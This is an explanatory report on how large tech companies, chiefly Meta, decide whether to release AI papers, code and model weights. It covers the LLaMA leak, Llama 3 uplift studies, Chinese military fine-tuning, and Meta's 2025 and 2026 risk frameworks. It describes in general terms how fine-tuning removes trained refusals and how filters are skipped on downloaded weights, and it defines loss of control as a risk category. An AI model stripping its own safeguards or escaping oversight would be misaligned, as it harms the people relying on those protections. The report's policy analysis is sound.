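# How Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon decide what AI research and models to release, and what they hold back as dangerous

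## What an AI lab can release, and why some releases cannot be undone

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each employ large groups of AI researchers. Through the 2010s those groups acted, to differing degrees, like well-funded university departments, publishing papers, posting code and letting outsiders download finished models. AI systems have since become useful for writing software, imitating voices and designing proteins, and the same abilities can help someone attack a computer network, run a fraud or work on a weapon. Each company therefore has to decide, for each paper and model, what to release, to whom and in what form. The form matters because a company can switch off some kinds of release at any time but can never take back others.

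### What there is to release

An AI model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, often over weeks of computing on text, images or other data, until the model's output becomes useful. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released for download in October 2026, has 816 billion weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A lab that has finished a model also has the training code, the data and know-how, and it can publish any of these without the others.

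| What the lab releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and rebuild it, given the skill and the computing power | Whatever the paper leaves out |
| Code | Repeat the procedure, often on other data | The data and the trained model |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train another model on it | The trained model |
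| Weights | Run the model privately, study its insides, retrain it, pass copies on | A licence, and the option of going to court over it |
| Paid interface (API) | Send the model requests from other software, and sometimes order extra training on the maker's servers | The weights, the filters, the usage records and the off switch |
| Product, such as a chatbot | Use the model as the maker has set it up | All of the above, and control over every feature |

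*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access to a model: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. A lab can publish a paper about a model at any of these levels. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives Google's Flamingo, a model that answers questions about images, as its example of a fully closed model, but Google's researchers described Flamingo in a public paper.

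### What the maker gives up with the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it. Meta does this with Muse Spark, the closed model it launched in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes automated systems that search live traffic for problems the tests missed, and guardrails in the product around the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once people run the weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer spot a pattern of abuse or trace a particular misuse to anyone. This account deserves some trust because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

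Someone with a private copy of a model can also remove its safeguards against harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. They run on the maker's servers, so someone with a private copy can leave them out; *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights, but fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can undo them with far less data and computing than the original training needed. Once one person has done this, the altered copy can circulate like any other file. Tse and colleagues add that people sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on ordinary, harmless data.

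Watermarks that identify AI-made text or images also become unreliable once a model's weights are released. A company that runs the model itself can add a watermark to everything the model produces, but a user with the weights can skip that step or retrain the model to stop producing the mark.

Flaws are also harder to fix once a model's weights have been released. If someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the maker changes the copy on its servers and every user has the fix. With downloaded weights, the maker can only publish a new version, and products that other developers have built on the old version keep the flaw until those developers replace it.

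People call a weight release irreversible because the developer cannot recall the weights. Websites that host models can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Muse Spark Open went up on the same day on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even if Meta had quickly changed its mind, three competitors would have had to act as well. Because released weights cannot be recalled, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats everything a developer does before release as so important.

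Once a lab releases a model's weights, its only remaining control is the licence. A licence deters companies with lawyers and something to lose, but it does little to stop anyone who means harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

A company that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot recall weights it has already released. A weight release therefore carries future risks as well as present ones, because better fine-tuning methods or software tools may later draw out abilities that nobody found in testing.

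Waiting to release a model's weights also delays benefits, which people arguing about misuse tend to overlook. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone, and people can adapt one to a language that no large company supports. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may well outweigh the added risk, and for stronger ones much depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

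Hardware requirements used to provide some protection too. Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing power and expertise. Running them, at least, is getting easier. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple M5 Ultra Mac Studio desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes more hardware.

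### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", but "open source" and "open-weight" mean different things. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) uses both terms in one sentence about the same release.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the terms of use vary. "Open source", a term from software, has stricter requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, has also written one for AI. Under it, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.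 The data itself may stay private. According to an article on All Things Open, requiring developers to publish whole datasets could have forced them to break copyright law.

Few well-known releases from large companies qualify as open source. The best-known example that doesn't is Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. The Open Source Initiative objects in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that the licence restricts both who may use the models and what for. Meta now describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", which is accurate, and distributes it under its own licence, which limits commercial use.

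Someone who wants to misuse a model needs its weights but has little use for its training data. A scientist who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, or to check the developer's account of how it was made, also needs the data and code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues more generally that risks and benefits depend on exactly which components a developer releases. An open-weight release therefore seems to carry most of the misuse risk of a fully open one but only part of its scientific value.

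### Why four businesses gave so much away

Of the companies' motives for publishing, recruitment has the best evidence. In the 2010s the companies had the data and computing power that AI research had begun to need, and they hired researchers from universities, where a career depends on publication. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, said that publishing there was "a requirement", and that to hire scientists and forbid them to discuss their work would "ruin their career" (Shead, *Facebook's AI director explained why some of the world's brightest minds*). Apple did forbid it until that December, when its director of AI research announced that the company would start to publish to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE (2016).

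*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 18,000 people who submitted a paper for the first time, between 2017 and 2020, to a leading AI conference that also makes rejected papers public. It compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar backgrounds and referee scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or IBM by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. This shows that the firms hire people who publish, but not that researchers choose employers who will let them keep publishing. LeCun's testimony and Apple's change of course are better evidence for the second claim.

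Even then, the same study found, researchers who had joined a top firm were publishing roughly 57 per cent less five years after the move than those who had taken tenure-track university posts. The firms were also more selective about releasing code than papers. In a random sample of 519 papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that code was released less often for papers with a larger share of industry authors. A paper brings scientific credit to its authors and the company, and it gives away less than working code does.

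Releasing software and models also brings in outside labour. Meta has said it hoped that giving away PyTorch, its toolkit for building AI models, and later Llama would spread its technology and let it gain from other people's improvements and safety fixes. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects these statements, along with Mark Zuckerberg's remark that the company was not doing this out of altruism. A memo leaked from Google in 2023 similarly argued that open-source work would out-compete both Google and OpenAI, so Google should "own the ecosystem" in which it happened.

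The remaining motive is to weaken rivals, though the case for it rests more on inference. A company that earns its money from advertising or cloud rental loses little when it gives a model away, while a competitor that sells access to a similar model has to cut its price. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) reports that for-profit organisations were 14 to 18 per cent less likely than others to open-source a model, but that the largest technology companies were 20 per cent more likely to do so than other for-profit organisations. This is consistent with the motive but doesn't prove it, since large companies also have more to gain from recruitment and from outside improvements.

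### The Transformer paper and the turn towards withholding

The publication that did most to change the companies' minds was Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, a design for translating between languages. The leading systems then worked through a sentence one word at a time. In a Transformer, every position draws directly on every other through a calculation called attention, so many chips can share the work of training at once. The paper disclosed nearly everything a competitor would want: the number and size of the layers, the formulas, the training schedule, the public dataset of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, and the hardware, a single machine with eight graphics chips that trained the larger version in three and a half days.

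Competitors built on it, OpenAI most successfully. The T in its GPT models stands for Transformer, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites the Google paper for the design but withholds the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. Google could not recall the idea, just as it could not have recalled a set of released weights, although using the idea took others years of work and a great deal of money. A DeepMind researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) could not imagine the company publishing such a paper now.

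The usual compromise between releasing a model and withholding it is staged release, which OpenAI introduced with its text generator GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It then released larger versions in steps, ending with the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights, in November. Staged release now usually means opening a model to successively larger groups and checking for harm before each step.

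Companies hold back research and models for three reasons. They may fear misuse, they may not want to help a competitor, or they may want to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. For example, a training set may contain copyrighted books, or a study may make the company's own product look bad. Companies often have more than one of these reasons and do not always say which one decided the matter. OpenAI was unusually open about its reasons in the GPT-4 report, which cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" for withholding details. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that some leading firms have presented stricter licences as responsible gatekeeping.

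The form of a release seldom shows whether a company is trying to prevent misuse or protect its commercial lead. Offering a model through an API instead of as a download serves both aims, because the company can block dangerous requests and charge for harmless ones. Who gets an exception and what ends the withholding are more informative. A company worried about misuse has reason to give vetted researchers access, and to withhold even work that no competitor could sell. A company protecting its lead can publish once that lead is gone. DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers looks like an attempt to protect its lead, because a dangerous method is just as dangerous six months later unless someone has used the time to build a defence.

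## Meta's Llama models, 2023 to 2025: from researchers only to anyone

In November 2022 Meta took down a public demonstration of a language model after three days. Less than two years later it let almost anyone download Llama 3.1, which it described as a rival to the best closed models. In February 2025 it set out in writing when it would refuse to release a model at all.

### Galactica and the LLaMA leak

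The 2022 demonstration was of Galactica, a language model for scientists whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. Meta advertised it as able to summarise research, solve maths problems and write scientific code. Users soon got it to produce plausible falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta removed the demo on 17 November, according to VentureBeat. Ross Taylor, who led the team of eight, later wrote that they had been overstretched and had released the demo "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

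Meta withdrew the demo but left the model available. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) quotes the team's statement, which still offered the models to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. The Conversation reported that the code remained open to anyone. If Meta had mainly feared deliberate misuse, it would have had more reason to withdraw the model than the demo, which ran on Meta's own servers. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the company withdrew the demo so that people would not be "misled into using it".

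Meta announced its next language model, LLaMA, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. This time people had to apply for access, which Meta said it would grant case by case to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories, under a licence for non-commercial research. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta's stated purpose, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". When someone asked Yann LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, why there was a form, he said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

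The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reports that someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests. The link was to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there was no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's code page for the model. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies, and at least one copy went offline. It told reporters that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness".

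An application form lets a company choose who first receives a model, but it doesn't stop those people from copying it. Each approved applicant had the complete weights, so one careless or defiant recipient could defeat the vetting of all the others. Approving more researchers makes a release more useful to science but also makes a leak more likely. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the leak had left the model "in the worst place of all". Anyone willing to ignore Meta's rules could get the model right away, while people who respected them still had to apply.

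On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, calling the leak regrettable but predictable (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment. Either would have let researchers use the model without holding the weights. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science but declined to comment further.

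There was little evidence at that point that the leak had caused harm. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, had predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". The uses of LLaMA the senators cited three months later were people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot called Alpaca, which its makers took down partly because it gave false answers. Harm could have gone unnoticed, though, because nobody can see what people do with a model on their own computers.

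### Llama 2 and the licence

Less than five months after the leak, Meta stopped vetting applicants. From 18 July 2023, anyone who supplied contact details and accepted a licence could download Llama 2 and build commercial products on it.

Some terms of Llama 2's license protected Meta's business. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Only users in the month before the release counted, so a start-up that passed the limit later did not need permission. Fortune (2023) named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the rivals Meta had in mind, and found the clause odd given Zuckerberg's praise of open source. The license also barred anyone from using Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model. Other terms, set out in Meta's acceptable use policy, prohibited misuse such as military work, espionage,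 weapons development and incitement to violence.

The commercial terms are much easier to enforce, because a company with 700 million users cannot hide what its products run on.

Meta kept this arrangement for Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July and later versions. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion weights, six times as many as the largest model in the 2023 leak.

### Zuckerberg's case for open models

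Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, and it remains the fullest statement of why Meta released weights. The senators and several safety researchers had objected the year before, in response to the leak, but their objections are also relevant to the essay's claims.

Zuckerberg compared open AI models to Linux, the free operating system that started out behind commercial versions of Unix and overtook them as developers everywhere worked on it. He expected AI to follow the same course. He argued that developers can fine-tune an open-weight model on private data without sending that data to anyone, and can avoid depending on a supplier who may change the price or the rules. He estimated that running the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about half as much as running a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison with Linux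 is loose, because programmers can propose changes to Linux's shared code, whereas Meta alone trained each Llama model and did not publish the data.

The senators accepted most of the benefits of full access. They acknowledged in their letter that it allows research that closed systems make difficult, and that concentrating AI expertise in a few places could entrench the incumbent technology companies. Zuckerberg also raised the concentration of power, and the two sides hardly differed on it.

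Mark Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own interest. Apple's control of the iPhone had constrained what Meta could build, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI too. Meta did not sell access to its models, so giving one away cost it little revenue, and competition was close enough that no single release would give up a lasting lead. This argument explains Meta's conduct well, but it depends on Meta's circumstances and would weaken if Meta began to sell access or built a model well ahead of everyone else's.

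On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidents from deliberate harm. He thought open models should be safer against accidents because many outsiders can examine them. The senators agreed that outsiders could find flaws and help fix them, but said that a company can update a centralised model in response to abuse, while a released one "will always be available to bad actors". Both points can be true, because scrutiny helps people who install the corrected version but doesn't stop others from deliberately keeping the old one.

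For deliberate harm by individuals and small groups, Zuckerberg proposed comparing models with search engines. Because models learn from information already on the internet, the first question is whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with a quick search. This is a version of marginal risk, and it suits some dangers better than others. The senators gave the example of a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote. A swindler needs no secret knowledge to write such a note but lacks the time to write thousands, each tailored to its victim. A model can do that writing, and a search engine can't. Meta did train later Llama models to refuse more requests, though people with the weights can undo that training.

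Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a different objection in his newsletter in March 2023. He wrote that nobody fully knows what these models can do, so each release makes it more likely that someone will find a dangerous ability in a model that is already widely available. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so Clark had a commercial interest too, but his point stands regardless, because a comparison with search engines covers only the abilities that someone has thought to test.

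Zuckerberg also argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will keep small attackers in check because they have more computing power. That is plausible for a social network filtering spam. Greater computing power helps less when the victim is a pensioner scammed over the phone, or when an attack takes days and the defence, such as a vaccine, takes months.

Finally, he argued that keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, because its spies are skilled and a model's weights fit on a portable drive. He wrote that it would mainly deprive American universities, start-ups and allies of access.

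### The uplift studies for Llama 3

By then, Meta had tried to measure what Zuckerberg said mattered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on the new models, reports two uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model.

The first was about hacking, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes it in more detail. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, 31 of them experts in attacking computer systems and 31 with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice target from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with access to the internet but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different target of similar difficulty, with Llama 3.1 405B as well as the internet. The researchers recorded how many phases of an attack people completed, from mapping the network to gaining fuller control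 of the machine, and how long each phase took.

With Llama, the novices completed 22 per cent more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer, and one said the AI was "as bad as I am" at the task. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases with or without Llama.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible, which goes further than their data allow. Results varied so much from person to person that the study could detect only large effects, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. A real gain of 22 per cent for novices would have looked much the same as what they saw. Everyone also used Llama second, so people may have done better because they had just practised, or worse because the session ran into their next meeting. The paper lists both as possible distortions. The study is good evidence that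 Llama did not turn novices into capable hackers within an hour, but it leaves smaller effects uncertain.

The second study concerned chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for an attack, including how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet. The others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the chance of success, using a procedure meant to reduce bias and disagreement among them. Meta found no significant improvement in the scores of teams with Llama 3, either in the pooled results or when it analysed the two types of weapon and the two model sizes (70 billion and 405 billion parameters)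 separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from such weapons.

The account of this study mentions a calculation to check that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't give the number of teams or the difference between the two groups' scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the result rules out a moderate effect. A written plan also leaves out the laboratory work, where a would-be attacker could fail for reasons that a chatbot could not fix.

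Other results at the time were similar. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published studies and found that every study comparing access to a language model with access to the internet reported no significant increase in risk. These included a study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, half of whom were biologists with doctorates. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but had not given full details.

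For a decision about releasing weights, the more serious gap is that neither write-up describes a version of Llama fine-tuned for attacks, which releasing the weights makes possible. The participants used Llama as an assistant, much as a customer of a closed model would. In a separate test, Llama 3 tried to break into a Windows machine on its own, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. For that test, Wan and colleagues do concede that a skilled user who fine-tuned the model or built better software around it might succeed.

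All of these results are for models from 2023 and 2024. Later models are far more capable, so the studies are now useful mainly as a record of what Meta knew when it released Llama 3.

### Llama and China's military

Three months after Zuckerberg's essay, Reuters reported a case that tested his argument about China. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to produce ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions.

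The accounts are unclear about which Llama model ChatBIT was built on. Pomfret and Pang say it was Llama 2, released in February 2023, but Llama 2 came out that July. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also links ChatBIT to Llama 2, but the details he gives, a trillion units of training text and a paper from February 2023, fit the original LLaMA. If it was the original, ChatBIT was built on the one version that Meta had tried to restrict to approved researchers. Its makers would have either received Meta's approval or, more probably, used one of the copies in circulation.

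ChatBIT's quality is hard to judge. It beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two automatic scores that mostly measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Press reports that it outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4 seem to come from a claim about Vicuna. No outside source has confirmed that the Chinese military put it into service. Pineau called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of words used to train most models. This is the wrong comparison, because fine-tuning builds on the original training and needs far less data, but she was right to ask what new ability the tool had.

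Cheung, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, found other examples. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, and reported that scores improved by 25 to 31 per cent. A group at the arms manufacturer NORINCO worked on putting Llama 2 into battlefield simulations, and police researchers studied using it to sort reports and predict where officers would be needed. Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities, but question-answering trials and simulations are weak evidence for that. His description of the licence's ban on military use as a "paper tiger" is better supported.

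Meta said that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a further statement in which the company dismissed the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of Llama as irrelevant when China was investing so heavily and Chinese companies were releasing open models of their own. Meta's reply addressed the ChatBIT report but not Cheung's, which covered several projects and a later version of Llama.

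On 4 November, days after the reports, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meyer doubts that this was a reaction to the reports, because assembling that many partners would take more than a few days. The announcement made it clearer that Meta would exempt its own government from its ban on military use but could not enforce the ban on other governments. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls on AI.

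The episode supports Zuckerberg on one point. China had capable developers and open models of its own, so withholding Llama would probably not have denied its army a tool like ChatBIT for long. William Hannas of Georgetown University told Reuters he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar". But Meta had presented its ban on military use as a safeguard, and the ban had no visible effect.

### The 2025 framework

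The senators had asked in June 2023 whether Meta had any policy on when a model should not be public. Meta (2025) answered twenty months later with its first Frontier AI Framework, following a commitment that it and other companies had signed in May 2024. The framework covers catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. For each, it describes threat scenarios, such as a model finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that would take an expert team a month or more to find. Meta uses the framework to assign each new leading model to one of three risk levels.

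| Level | The test | What Meta promises |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but would not enable it | Keep the model from outsiders and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release is possible, with safeguards that depend on the form of release |

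Meta's promise to withhold a high-risk model is clear and covers every form of external release, not only the release of weights, but narrow definitions limit how often it would apply. A model "uniquely" enables a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Meta measures uplift against what people can already do with existing resources, including existing AI models. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody can bring it about at the same scale and cost with present tools. If a competitor released the weights of a dangerous model, an equally dangerous one from Meta would add little by these tests, and Meta could release it too. This follows from judging models by their marginal risk, but it also allows the least cautious developer to lower the standard for the rest. Military uses such as ChatBIT are not among the listed outcomes.

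The framework also leaves much to Meta's own judgement. It gives no numerical threshold for significant uplift, because Meta thinks the science of testing is not good enough to set one, and it does not commit Meta to a fixed set of tests. Senior managers make the final assessment. Outside experts may advise, but nobody outside Meta can block a release.

Meta can release a high-risk model once it has reduced the risk to moderate. Its examples of ways to do this include fine-tuning, filters against misuse and blocking users by country. Filters and country blocks work on Meta's servers but not on a downloaded copy. Under the framework, tests should account for how Meta plans to release a model and what tools an attacker might add. A strict reading would require testing downloadable models without the safeguards that a user can remove. The framework lets Meta decide how strictly to apply this,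 and says that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly.

Llama 4 followed in April 2025, again with downloadable weights. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists two versions, with 109 and 400 billion weights, and a third, Behemoth, with nearly 2 trillion, which Meta announced without a release date. The Llama 4 licence did not give people living in the European Union, or companies based there, rights to the models that handle both images and text, although Europeans could still use products that others built on them. Meta blamed "regulatory uncertainties" around the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder, so its most conspicuous restriction on Llama 4 was motivated by legal concerns rather than by the dangers in its framework.

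That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. Over the following year Meta began to mix open releases with closed ones.

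## Meta's Muse Spark: closed in April 2026, a version opened in October

In April 2026 Meta launched a new language model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. Meta's chief AI officer later said the model had set off warnings about biological risk during training. Then in October Meta let outsiders download a later version. It has only partly explained how it decided this version was safe to release.

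### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta built around Alexandr Wang in 2025, developed Muse Spark. According to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck*, Meta hired Wang from Scale AI, which he had co-founded, in a deal valued at $14 billion because Zuckerberg felt that Meta was fading in the AI race. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called the model a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the 8 April launch as a clean break from Llama, which had done only moderately well with users and in independent rankings. Muse Spark was proprietary, but Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

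Meta published a long post about its safety work with the launch but did not explain there why the weights stayed private. Wang gave a reason in June, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk, and that several other risks were also elevated. telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, which quotes him, adds that he saw rival labs running into the same problem.

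On 10 August Zuckerberg set out a new philosophy for Meta in an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, and promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon". Mixpeek, a software company, dates the release of Muse Glimmer to the same day. Meta made the 30-billion-weight model by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, here Muse Spark. Glimmer came with the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. A Hugging Face user, arpecious, has since posted a model under a new name, *Optime 30B*, with Glimmer's model card still attached.

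Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder followed on 12 October. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported Meta's claim that Wonder matched ChatGPT and Claude, but Meta published no benchmark results to support it. On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open and confirmed that Wonder would stay closed. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wang as saying that Meta would "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of "both safety and capabilities".

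| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | 10 August | Open, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | Closed until October |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | 15 October | Open, under Meta's own licence |

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's own engineers, explains that Muse Spark Open is the August version, 1.2, with more safety training, and that it has the same base model as the closed version 1.3. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, before the shorter stages that shape how the model behaves. Meta has therefore kept back the later training of version 1.3, which other developers can try to match. Meta did not say in its October announcement whether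 the April model, the one that worried Wang, had this base too, so Muse Spark Open may be closely related to that model or quite different from it.

### The 2026 framework

Meta replaced its release rules, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April, the day before Muse Spark came out. The new framework keeps the three risk levels but changes their tests and consequences. It also adds loss of control as a third kind of catastrophe, alongside cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

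| Level | The test in 2026 | What Meta promises in 2026 | The 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of deployment | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower | Stop |
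| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower | Do not release |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the form of release | Release |

For high-risk models, the change is mostly in wording, because the 2025 version already let Meta release such a model once it had reduced the risk. The change is substantive for critical models, which Meta used to promise to stop developing and may now keep developing under conditions. Those conditions are not entirely clear. The framework's table requires risks "within acceptable levels", while the text below it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, which is stricter.

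Meta has also made the upper levels easier to reach. The old test was whether a model "uniquely enables" an attack, meaning that it is the essential controlling factor, which few models would ever be. The new test is whether it "substantially contributes", meaning that it is a material factor. More models should therefore count as high or critical, but the label alone no longer stops any of them.

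The new version also partly fixes a flaw in the old one, which could treat a dangerous Meta model as acceptable if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one. The hacking scenarios now compare what an attacker can do using the model against the cost and time the attack would take without any frontier AI. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still lets the control group use existing AI models. If that group uses a competitor's open model, the study could measure much less uplift from Meta's model than a comparison without frontier AI would. The framework has no rule for cases where the two comparisons give different results.

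Two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, make the decisions. They assign the risk level based on tests of the model before Meta adds safeguards. After a second assessment with the safeguards in place, either of them can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release, though another passage requires the chief AI officer's approval for deployment. The chief AI officer is Wang, whom Meta hired to make its models competitive. Staff can report breaches confidentially, but the reports go to the same two executives and an internal governance team.

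Zuckerberg proposed a further check in August. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta was giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This would be better than leaving the decision to Wang and one colleague. Its effectiveness depends on how willing the directors are to oppose Zuckerberg, who acknowledges in the same passage that Meta is a founder-controlled company. Meta's October announcement says Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds but doesn't mention a review by the board.

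### Testing a model that strangers can retrain

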